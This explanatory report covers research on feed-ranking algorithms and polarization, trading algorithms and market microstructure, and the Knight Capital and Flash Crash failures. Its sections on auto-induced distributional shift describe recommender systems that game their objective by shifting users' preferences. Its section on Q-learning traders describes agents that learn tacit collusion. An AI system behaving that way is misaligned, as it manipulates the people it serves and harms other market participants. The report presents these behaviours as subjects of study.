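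One remedy would be to rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of what they click on. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, for each person, the ten posts out of about twenty that the person most wanted to see. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed posts from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the opposing one. People may want a calmer feed partly because it spares them criticism of their own side.

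This simulation could choose from only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform with millions of posts might find polite political opponents whom people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The survey measured their reactions to individual posts, and those reactions may not last.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

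Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people used it (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A large language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension treated posts with at least four of these features as likely to polarize people.

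The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days served as a baseline. In one trial, the extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of a random half of the participants. In a second trial, with different people, it inserted more of these posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer of the hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

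People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, and people who saw more reported more of both. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Reposting, liking and time on the site did not change significantly. This suggests that X could show fewer such posts without losing much activity, though a larger study might detect a small loss.

The changes in warmth were small and uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The follow-up survey came one day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. But the two trials gave opposite results, as they should if the posts were responsible. About three quarters of participants also said they had not noticed any effect of the extension, so they are less likely to have given the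 answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, over six months around the 2024 election. The first alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion or reasoning. The second also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

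Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On the same 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. When Stray and colleagues tested the alternatives separately, two had significant effects: the one that also moved outrage down the feed and the one that added news.

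The average person spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The extra time on X is surprising if X's own ranking already keeps people on the site for as long as possible. The X result suggests that a platform can sometimes make its feed less divisive without losing users' time, but the Facebook and Reddit results show that this isn't always true.

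People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this difference came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes, which may have replaced posts people liked with posts that annoyed or depressed them. The experiment found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

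A fall of 0.027 standard deviations is slightly smaller than the effect the Meta experiment was designed to detect, so the two results don't really conflict. The fall was also in one of ten main outcomes the researchers tested. If none of the ten had changed, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the 5 percent level. The finding is more believable because Piccardi's experiment had already found something similar.

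The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so participants probably still saw the usual feed much of the time. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because writers and politicians would then have a reason to post differently. That is plausible, but an experiment on individual users can't test it.

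### Do feeds make people easier to predict?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that software rewarded for clicks can find posts that people like, but can also change the people so that they become easier to predict and click more. He suggests that this may push them towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are more predictable. The software could do this without understanding politics or intending the effect, as long as its training rewarded whatever increased clicks.

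*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a recommender could make its users more predictable. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making clicks easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by changing what people like or by driving away people who are hard to predict. For example, a news site that publishes inflammatory stories may lose its moderate readers, and its software will then seem more accurate because the remaining readers are easier to predict.

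Whether feed-ranking software learns to change people so that they click more depends on how engineers train it. If the training rewards only the next click, the software gets no credit for changing someone in a way that produces more clicks next month. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" in this case, because changing the person would still improve later scores but the training doesn't reward the software for it. They wanted to know whether a small change in training could reveal the incentive.

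One of their tests is a guessing game. In each round, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the square of each error. Normally the best guess for both is zero, which gives an average total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 if each number has a variance of 1. But whenever the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is zero in the next round. A program can exploit this by always guessing zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second. Its average penalty on the second number rises to about 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, but it has no penalty on the first. Its total falls from 2 to about 1.25 because its guesses changed the number it was supposed to predict.

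With ordinary training, which corrects each guess by its immediate error, the program did not learn to exploit the loophole. The researchers then added a second layer of training that ran several copies of the program side by side. It repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and made small random changes to their settings. This layer compared results after many rounds, so it could reward a copy that had made its own later guesses easier. Many of the programs then exploited the loophole, although nobody had changed the penalty.

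The researchers found something similar in a simulated news site, where the second layer made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. They had written the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests, so the result shows that a training method can increase such a change, not that real people change this way. They also tried moving programs between separate copies of each environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made earlier. This removed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

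*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Russell and others, also used a simulation to study how such a system might harm its users. It compared a recommender that was rewarded only for satisfying users with one that was also penalised for shifting their preferences. The first recommender's users were satisfied in the end, but only because their tastes had changed. It scored 7.49 against the penalised recommender's 5.28 when judged by the preferences users had at the end, but −0.08 against 6.21 when judged by the preferences they had started with.

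This makes the problem hard to detect from the outside. When a platform surveys its users, its feed may already have influenced their tastes. The penalty is also hard to define, because people's tastes change for good reasons too, such as hearing a convincing argument. Someone has to decide which changes the software should avoid causing.

It is unclear how far this applies to a real feed. X's score gives a post no direct credit for changing what a person will like next month, so in Krueger's terms the incentive is probably hidden from the model. But the trials platforms use to choose settings could work like the second layer of training in the guessing game. If a setting increased engagement by gradually changing people's tastes, the company might adopt it without knowing why it worked.

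Feeds can also become more extreme even if no one's preferences change. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site and asked hundreds of people to choose articles from a ranked list. People with more extreme views were more likely to highlight an article, the site's version of a like or a share. When the ranking gave extra weight to highlights and showed the left and the right different lists, the articles that extreme readers preferred rose to the top. More moderate readers on the same side then saw those articles first and clicked on them more often. They did so because of where the articles appeared, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

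The closest field evidence so far for Russell's claim is the finding that X's ranked feed increased engagement and changed some people's views and the accounts they followed. The finding also fits a simpler explanation, that the feed promoted conservative posts and these persuaded some readers. The researchers did not test whether people became easier to predict. They found no effect on affective polarization or partisanship, which is some evidence that ranking does not quickly drive people to extremes, though seven weeks may be too short to tell.

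A direct test of Russell's claim would need a platform to assign people at random, for a year or more, either to a feed trained only on immediate reactions or to one trained to increase their engagement over months. Researchers would show both groups the same new posts and use one fixed model to predict their reactions. If the model predicted the second group better, and that group's tastes had also moved further from where they started, that would be good evidence for the claim. Using the same model and posts for both groups matters because the platform might otherwise predict people better just by having collected more data about them.

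### Compulsive use and young people

People can also use a feed compulsively, scrolling despite wanting to stop or cut down, even if their views don't change. Longer use isn't necessarily compulsive, since people also spend more time on things they enjoy. Ranking made people spend much more time on Facebook and Instagram, while Twitter's users said they wanted its ranked posts only slightly more than the chronological ones. Together, these results could mean that ranking encourages compulsive use, or just that a ranked feed is more convenient.

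Averages may also hide the people most affected. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had X's feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, but half had it open for less than about 19 minutes. A minority of heavy users therefore accounted for much of the total, and a feed could harm some of them without changing the average effect much.

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, tested compulsive use more directly. They temporarily paid a random group of people to use social media less, and the group kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the earlier use was partly habit. Other participants received a tool for limiting their own future screen time and used it to cut down substantially, which they would have had little reason to do if they were already using their phones as much as they wanted. But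 the study looked at whole apps, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications, endless scrolling or the wish to keep up with friends.

Evidence about young people is more disputed, and it matters for the lawsuits over addictive design. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He points to the timing of the rise and to surveys in which heavy users, especially girls, report worse mental health. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She argued that studies that follow young people over time suggest that those who already have mental-health problems use social media more,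 or use it differently.

The feed experiments don't show which view is right. Neither the X experiment nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect on wellbeing, but participants in the first were about 50 years old on average, and the second recruited only adults and changed only what they saw on desktop computers. The average effect on teenagers could also be small while a few of them are seriously harmed. Even if Haidt is right about social media as a whole, ranking may not be the main cause of the harm, because teenagers can also compare themselves with their friends, suffer bullying and lose sleep on an app that shows the newest posts first.

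## How trading programs decide what to buy and sell

A trading firm can learn within a day whether its software is making money, while a platform may need a months-long experiment to learn how its feed affects people. Trading programs also tend to have narrower tasks than feeds do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes how quantitative hedge funds typically divide the work between a research team, which forecasts what a security is worth, and an execution team, which turns the forecasts into orders. A program that buys a share after its price dips does both jobs, but many programs do only the second, and some use no estimate of what a share is worth.

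### The order book

This is the order book for an invented, thinly traded share:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £102.00 | 50 |
| Sell | £101.00 | 30 |
| Sell | £100.50 | 20 |
| Buy | £99.50 | 40 |
| Buy | £99.00 | 60 |

The lowest price anyone is offering to sell at is £100.50, and the highest price anyone is offering to pay is £99.50. Traders call the £1 gap the spread and the halfway point, £100, the mid-price. Every order in the table is a limit order, which sets the worst price its owner will accept and stays open until somebody trades with it or the owner cancels it.

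Suppose someone now sends an order to buy 40 shares immediately at whatever price is available. The exchange's software matches it with the 20 shares at £100.50 and 20 of the 30 at £101, so the buyer pays £100.75 on average. The cheapest remaining offer is now £101, so the purchase itself has raised the mid-price to £100.25.

If several orders are waiting at the same price, most exchanges fill the oldest first, so placing an order early has some value even for a trader who is in no hurry.

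### Programs that carry out large orders

A pension fund that bought 100 of these shares at once would use up all three sell lines and pay an average of £101.40 each. An execution algorithm splits such an order into pieces. If it bought 20 shares at a time, and new sellers came in at £100.50 after each purchase, the fund would save £90. The risk is that no new sellers come in at that price, or that the price rises for some other reason while the program waits.

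The simplest execution algorithms send equal pieces of an order at equal intervals. Others follow the market's usual daily pattern. If a fifth of a day's trading normally happens in the last half hour, the program leaves a fifth of the order until then. More elaborate ones speed up or slow down as conditions change. Other traders can easily spot a regular pattern, buy first and sell to the fund at a higher price, so many programs randomly vary the size and timing of the pieces. A person at the fund still chooses the share, the quantity and the deadline.

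A second program, the router, chooses where to send each piece. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, counted 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same American shares. If another venue offers 20 shares at £100.60, the person buying 40 should get the second 20 there instead of paying £101. The router compares prices and fees, and estimates how likely each offer is to still be available when the order arrives. A trade on one exchange can alert faster firms, which then cancel their offers on the others before the router's second order gets there. The router may also try dark pools, which hide orders until they trade, to avoid revealing the fund's demand.

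### Programs that quote both prices

A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell shares. If it buys at £99.50 and sells at £100.50, it earns £1 a share without forecasting anything. But if sellers come more often than buyers, the firm accumulates shares whose price may fall.

In 2008 the mathematicians Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published a rule for adjusting quotes to this danger:

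reservation price = mid-price − inventory × risk aversion × variance × time left

The program centres its two quotes on the reservation price. Inventory is the number of shares it holds. Risk aversion is a number that people at the firm choose, much as X's staff choose the weight of a reply. Variance measures how widely the price swings per unit of time, and time left is the time until the firm stops trading. With a mid-price of 100, an inventory of 5, risk aversion of 0.1, variance of 4 and 0.5 of a day left, the reservation price is 100 − (5 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5) = 99.

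The model subtracts the pound because it puts a cost on risk, which grows with the square of the inventory. The cost is ½ × risk aversion × inventory² × variance × time left. Holding four shares costs £1.60, five cost £2.50 and six cost £3.60. A sixth share would add £1.10 of risk, so it is worth £98.90 to the firm. Selling one of the five would remove 90p of risk, so the firm would accept as little as £99.10 for it. The reservation price is halfway between these two prices, at £99.

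A second formula sets the gap between the quotes. It uses the same numbers and one more, which describes how quickly trade falls off as a quote moves away from the mid-price. With the value Avellaneda and Stoikov used in their simulations, 1.5, the gap is about £1.49, so the program bids £98.25 and offers to sell at £99.75. Its offer would be the lowest in the order book above, and the next buyer would take it. Two other bids would be higher than the program's, so few people would sell to it. Lowering both quotes therefore reduces the inventory without anyone deciding to sell it off. A firm that had sold five shares it didn't own would get a reservation price of £101, and its higher quotes would attract sellers instead.

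The rule's discount shrinks to nothing as time runs out because the model values whatever the firm still holds at the mid-price, but a firm with a large holding can't count on selling at that price. The model also treats customers as arriving at random, although some trade on information the firm lacks. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces an older line of theory in which the spread exists mainly to cover a dealer's losses to better-informed customers. In modern markets, some of those losses are to traders who are faster but have no special information.

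### Why speed pays

Suppose a market maker is offering 20 shares at £100.50 when a related futures contract jumps in Chicago, which makes each share worth £101.50. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer, while nine other firms' programs send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation has one chance in ten of arriving first. Otherwise, another firm buys the shares at the old price, which traders call sniping a stale quote, and the market maker loses £20.

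Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that exchanges create this problem by treating time as continuous and processing orders one at a time. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one firm's order is processed first, and that firm takes the profit. Each firm therefore has to spend on microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges to keep up, but none gains a lasting lead in speed because they all spend. Market makers also widen their spreads to cover the losses they expect, which raises costs for investors who don't compete on speed.

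For years nobody could measure these races well, because ordinary market data include the winner's trade but not the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. The data contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

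The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message arrived slightly after the runner-up's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

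A single race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost the winner money when measured one second later. Together, though, the races were worth roughly 0.005 percent of everything traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. That is small for a saver who trades twice a year, but not compared with the trading cost it adds to. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading against standing quotes by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The global figure is the weakest of these because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. At 537 races a day per share, worth £2 each, FTSE 100 shares in London would account for only about £27 million a year.

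As a remedy, Budish and colleagues propose holding auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval, treat them as simultaneous and match them at one price. The market maker could usually cancel a stale offer before the auction. If it didn't, firms trying to buy the shares would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up to what the shares were worth.

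Aldridge objects that no price can form between auctions, so prices take longer to reflect news. Her best evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Trading in small and medium-sized companies became cheaper and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' prices improved little. However, faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Taiwan's auctions had also been seconds apart, while those Budish and colleagues proposed would be fractions of a second apart, so the evidence is weaker against their proposal than against slow auctions. Aldridge also has an interest in the matter, which she discloses. Her company is developing a kind of dark pool, and her model ranks dark pools above both auctions and continuous trading.

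### Cheaper trading, and what happens under stress

Trading costs fell as markets moved from human dealers to electronic trading, partly because of trading programs. Aldridge cites Hendershott and colleagues (2011), who found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. They could test whether algorithmic trading caused these changes because the New York Stock Exchange had introduced automated quoting in 2003 for some shares before others. She also cites Brogaard and colleagues (2014), who found that high-frequency firms tend to buy when a price is about to rise permanently and to trade against temporary pricing errors, which moves prices towards their proper level faster.

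However, most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to work that Aquilina and colleagues cite. Even the fastest firms were then competing over thousandths of a second. The timing suggests that investors gained most when computers replaced people, and rather little as those computers got faster.

Averages are also a poor guide to bad days, and critics of high-frequency trading argue that its liquidity (the ability to trade promptly without moving the price much) disappears when investors most need it. The Avellaneda–Stoikov rule shows why that could happen even if every program works as designed. If the variance in the earlier example rises from 4 to 16, the reservation price drops from £99 to £96 and the gap between the quotes widens to about £2.09. The program's bid falls from £98.25 to about £94.95, although the mid-price is still £100.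 If many market makers own shares and use similar rules, their bids all fall at once. Anyone who has to sell then pushes the price down further, which raises the variance again.

High-frequency firms amplified the Flash Crash of May 2010 as liquidity dried up but did not start it, according to the research Aldridge cites. Human dealers were unreliable too, and some stopped answering their telephones during the crash of October 1987. Critics can fairly say that automated market makers are no more obliged to stay in the market than many human dealers were, and can leave much faster.

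### How much trading uses learned models

Everything described so far can run on fixed rules and a few measured numbers. It is hard to establish how much trading now depends on learned models. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, reported that software carried out about 80 percent of trades but that advanced AI drove only a minor share. Her evidence on advanced AI came from a 2017 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and that report is too old to describe trading in 2026.

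It is difficult to count the trading programs that use learned models, partly because a program can combine a learned model with fixed rules. The model may forecast the next minute's price while a fixed rule decides how to trade on that forecast. Firms also have good commercial reasons not to explain which parts are learned and which are fixed. Legal definitions of algorithmic trading cover both, so a regulator that counts algorithmic orders can't tell how many involved a learned model.

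The use of AI in trading seems to be growing. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The software adjusts only how long an order must wait before it can trade, and ordinary exchange rules govern everything else. Dou and colleagues also say that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading.

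Learned models might make traders' mistakes more alike. In a well-known 1993 experiment that Aldridge describes, Gode and Sunder filled a simulated market with programs that bid at random, the only rule being that they could not trade at a loss. The market still allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders. Aldridge points out that this result depends on the traders' errors being independent. Programs that learn from the same data, or run the same model, may all be wrong in the same direction.

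Svetlova quotes Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, who blamed simultaneous losses among AI models for the 12 to 13 percent fall in major share indices on 16 March 2020. The timing of the losses doesn't show that they caused the fall, since people were also selling on news of the pandemic.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Learning programs could also settle into behaviour that profits them at everyone else's expense, without any errors in the usual sense. Dou and colleagues tested this in a simulated market. Two programs each find out what a short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, will pay out, and choose how much of it to trade. A market maker sets the price from the total flow of orders, including random ones from "noise traders". Another group of investors ignores news about the payout and buys when the price is low and sells when it is high.

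Suppose an asset will pay 2, its price starts at 1, and each unit bought raises the price by 0.1.

| | Units bought by each program | Price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 and 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 and 1.11 |
| Both hold back | 2.50 and 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 and 1.25 |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 2.50 and 3.75 | 1.63 | 0.94 and 1.41 |

When two trading programs are buying the same asset, both earn more if both limit their purchases, because they push the price up less. But each could earn even more by buying extra while the other holds back, so economists expect this restraint to collapse unless something sustains it.

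The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every possible trade in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its present value. With 3,100 situations and 15 possible trades, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one entry. The new estimate is 99 percent of the old one plus 1 percent of the sum of the profit from the trade and 0.95 times the best value listed for the next situation. If the old estimate was 100, the profit 6 and the next situation's best value 100, the sum is 101 and the estimate rises to 100.01. At first the program mostly picks trades at random, but over time it more often picks the one with the highest estimated value.

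The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times. The two programs could not communicate, and nothing in their code referred to cooperation, but they still earned more than traders competing with each other would. They did this in one of two ways, depending on how noisy the market was.

In calm markets with many investors who ignore the news, the two programs learned a strategy that worked something like a threat. Both held back as long as the last price had moved only moderately. After an unusually large move, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which lost them both money, and then held back again. To check this, the researchers moved the price themselves. A tiny move produced no reaction, while medium and large ones produced reactions of similar size, as one would expect if the programs had learned a threshold. The programs captured about three quarters of the extra profit they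 would have made by acting as a single cartel instead of competing, which raised their profits by about 10 percent. This gain disappeared when the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs.

In noisy markets, the last price reveals too little for a threat to work, and the programs held back from heavy trading because they had learned badly. A program that trades heavily and gets unlucky records a large loss, lowers its estimate of the trade and rarely tries it again, so it never finds out that the trade was sound. A program that gets lucky repeats the trade until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and large trades suffer most because they are the most exposed to luck. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, the other lost money but did not react. Dou and colleagues call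 the threat "artificial intelligence" and the faulty learning "artificial stupidity".

Whether either case counts as "collusion" is disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that people who collude have a secret agreement, while these programs have neither an agreement nor an intention. That is a reasonable point about language, particularly for the noisy markets, where programs are not punished for competing. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier researchers would not have called that case collusion either. But in both cases trading became more expensive and prices less accurate. The harm was modest. In the calm market, each program earned about 54 per period at the expense of the investors who ignored the news, compared with about 49 at competitive levels.

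This simulation differs greatly from a real exchange. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their strategies stabilised. If each period lasted one second of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, that would take between about three and 8,500 years. A firm can train its program much faster in a simulator, but only against the firm's own imitation of its rivals' software. Real markets also change while programs learn, and they contain many more than two informed traders. In the simulations, restraint weakened as Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs towards nine. They describe the work as a proof of concept and call for models fitted to real data.

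Slow learning may not be much of a safeguard against collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learning method and found that two simulated firms setting product prices could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 percent of the simulations, the programs had learned to punish a one-period price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable. However, demand in the simulations was perfectly predictable, which makes a rival's behaviour much easier to learn than in a securities market full of random orders.

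A regulator would have no easy way to prevent this. Limiting how much a program can remember would make threats harder to learn, since they depend on the last price. But Dou and colleagues warn that it could also make the faulty learning worse, and the programs would then hold back for a different reason. Searching for messages between firms would find nothing. To detect either pattern, a regulator would have to test, as the researchers did, how the programs respond to a price shock or to a rival that suddenly trades more.

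## How trading errors outrun the people watching

A trading error can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff have found the cause, whereas the harm from trading programs that learned to hold back from competing would build up slowly, a little on each trade. Sometimes one firm's program malfunctions, as Knight Capital's did in August 2012, and an engineer who looked in the right place could fix it. In other cases every program works as its builders intended, but the programs react to one another in a way that nobody planned, so there is no faulty code to find. The Flash Crash of May 2010 seems to have come mainly from this kind of interaction.

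### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC investigated the failure and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight sent some of its orders to exchanges through a router called SMARS. The router took a customer's order, which Knight called a parent order, and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. It might fill a parent order for 1,000 shares with ten child orders of 100 shares each. To stop at ten, it needed a running count of the shares already traded.

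One part of the router's code, Power Peg, used this count to stop sending child orders once a parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of instructions. Power Peg would no longer stop if activated, but Knight did not retest it. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

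In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for the scheme, intended to replace Power Peg. They reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only on servers where the new code had replaced the old.

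The router ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The eighth server still had Power Peg, with its counter disabled, and the same flag would now activate it.

### Forty-five minutes on 1 August

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when customers' orders for pre-market trading caused Knight's software to send automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", and the software sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The wording wouldn't have helped either, since someone who knew that Power Peg was obsolete might have thought it was supposed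 to be disabled.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders with the flag set to "yes" and began sending child orders for each one without stopping. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, and nearly 19,000 for each of the 212 customer orders.

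Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned and would have to buy those shares back. Its own orders had moved many of the prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A firm that buys heavily pushes the price up, then pushes it back down when it has to sell. Knight lost over $460 million on the positions, about 7 percent of their combined size.

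Knight had several controls that could have limited the damage, but none covered this case. The router's limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. The unexplained trades went into a holding account with a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight also had automatic shutdowns that would stop trading when profits or losses went outside a set range, but they covered only some strategies at one of its trading groups.

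According to the SEC, senior staff saw large positions building up in the account at the opening. Their monitoring program raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and showed inaccurate figures. Because the account collected positions from several sources, the staff on the loop could not quickly tell where these had come from and did not know what to switch off.

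### Why the repair made it worse

The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a common response to a new fault, and the team had good reason to suspect code introduced that morning.

But those seven servers were working because they had the new code. Once the team removed it, incoming customer orders activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The old software had been harmless before the scheme began because no orders had arrived with the flag set to "yes". Now such orders were arriving, so restoring the old software could have worked only if the team had also cleared the flag or stopped accepting those orders.

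The team could instead have disconnected the router from the market without knowing what was wrong. That would have interrupted service to customers, which may be one reason people hesitated, but Knight also had no procedures for deciding when to do it. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had received a warning from a smaller error ten months earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and based its price quotes on that data when the market opened on Monday. The error cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

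### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

Knight's failure involved a single router, and its engineers could in principle have traced it to a single server, but the Flash Crash involved thousands of traders. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. All times below are p.m. New York time.

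By then, American share indices had already fallen more than 4 percent from the previous day's close, amid worsening economic news from Europe. At 2:32 a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

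The company had set the program to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. This is a sensible way to avoid swamping buyers in a calm market, but trading volume can rise without any more demand from people who want to keep what they buy. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast firms then traded the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000 a minute, it would try to sell 9,000, although no new buyers had arrived.

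At first, high-frequency firms and other traders bought the contracts. Some bought E-minis while selling the matching shares to profit from the difference in price, which passed the selling on to the stock market. But high-frequency firms don't want to hold large positions for long, and they soon began to sell. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The joint report called this a "hot potato" effect, because the same contracts were passing rapidly from firm to firm.

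By 2:45:28 the mutual-fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Share indices had fallen by a further 5 to 6 percent, mostly in about four and a half minutes. The order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This pause, a type of circuit breaker, applied when pending orders would have moved the E-mini's price by more than six index points, or about half a percent, in one burst. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them. It then restarted trading with an auction, as it does each morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

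CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) attributes the recovery to the pause, which gave traders time to offer to buy. CME owns the exchange, so it has an interest in this explanation, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the timing is strong evidence for the explanation. The mutual-fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, after prices had started to rise, so the recovery did not depend on that program stopping. The five-second pause gave programs enough time to submit new orders and an auction enough time to match them all at one price, though a person could not have worked out what had gone wrong that quickly.

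The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of them then fell much further. Trading firms had set their software to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could decide whether to continue. This was sensible for each firm, but many stopped at once and withdrew their offers to buy. For some shares, the only offers left were stub quotes, which market makers placed at absurd prices because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent within minutes and then returned to about $39.50.

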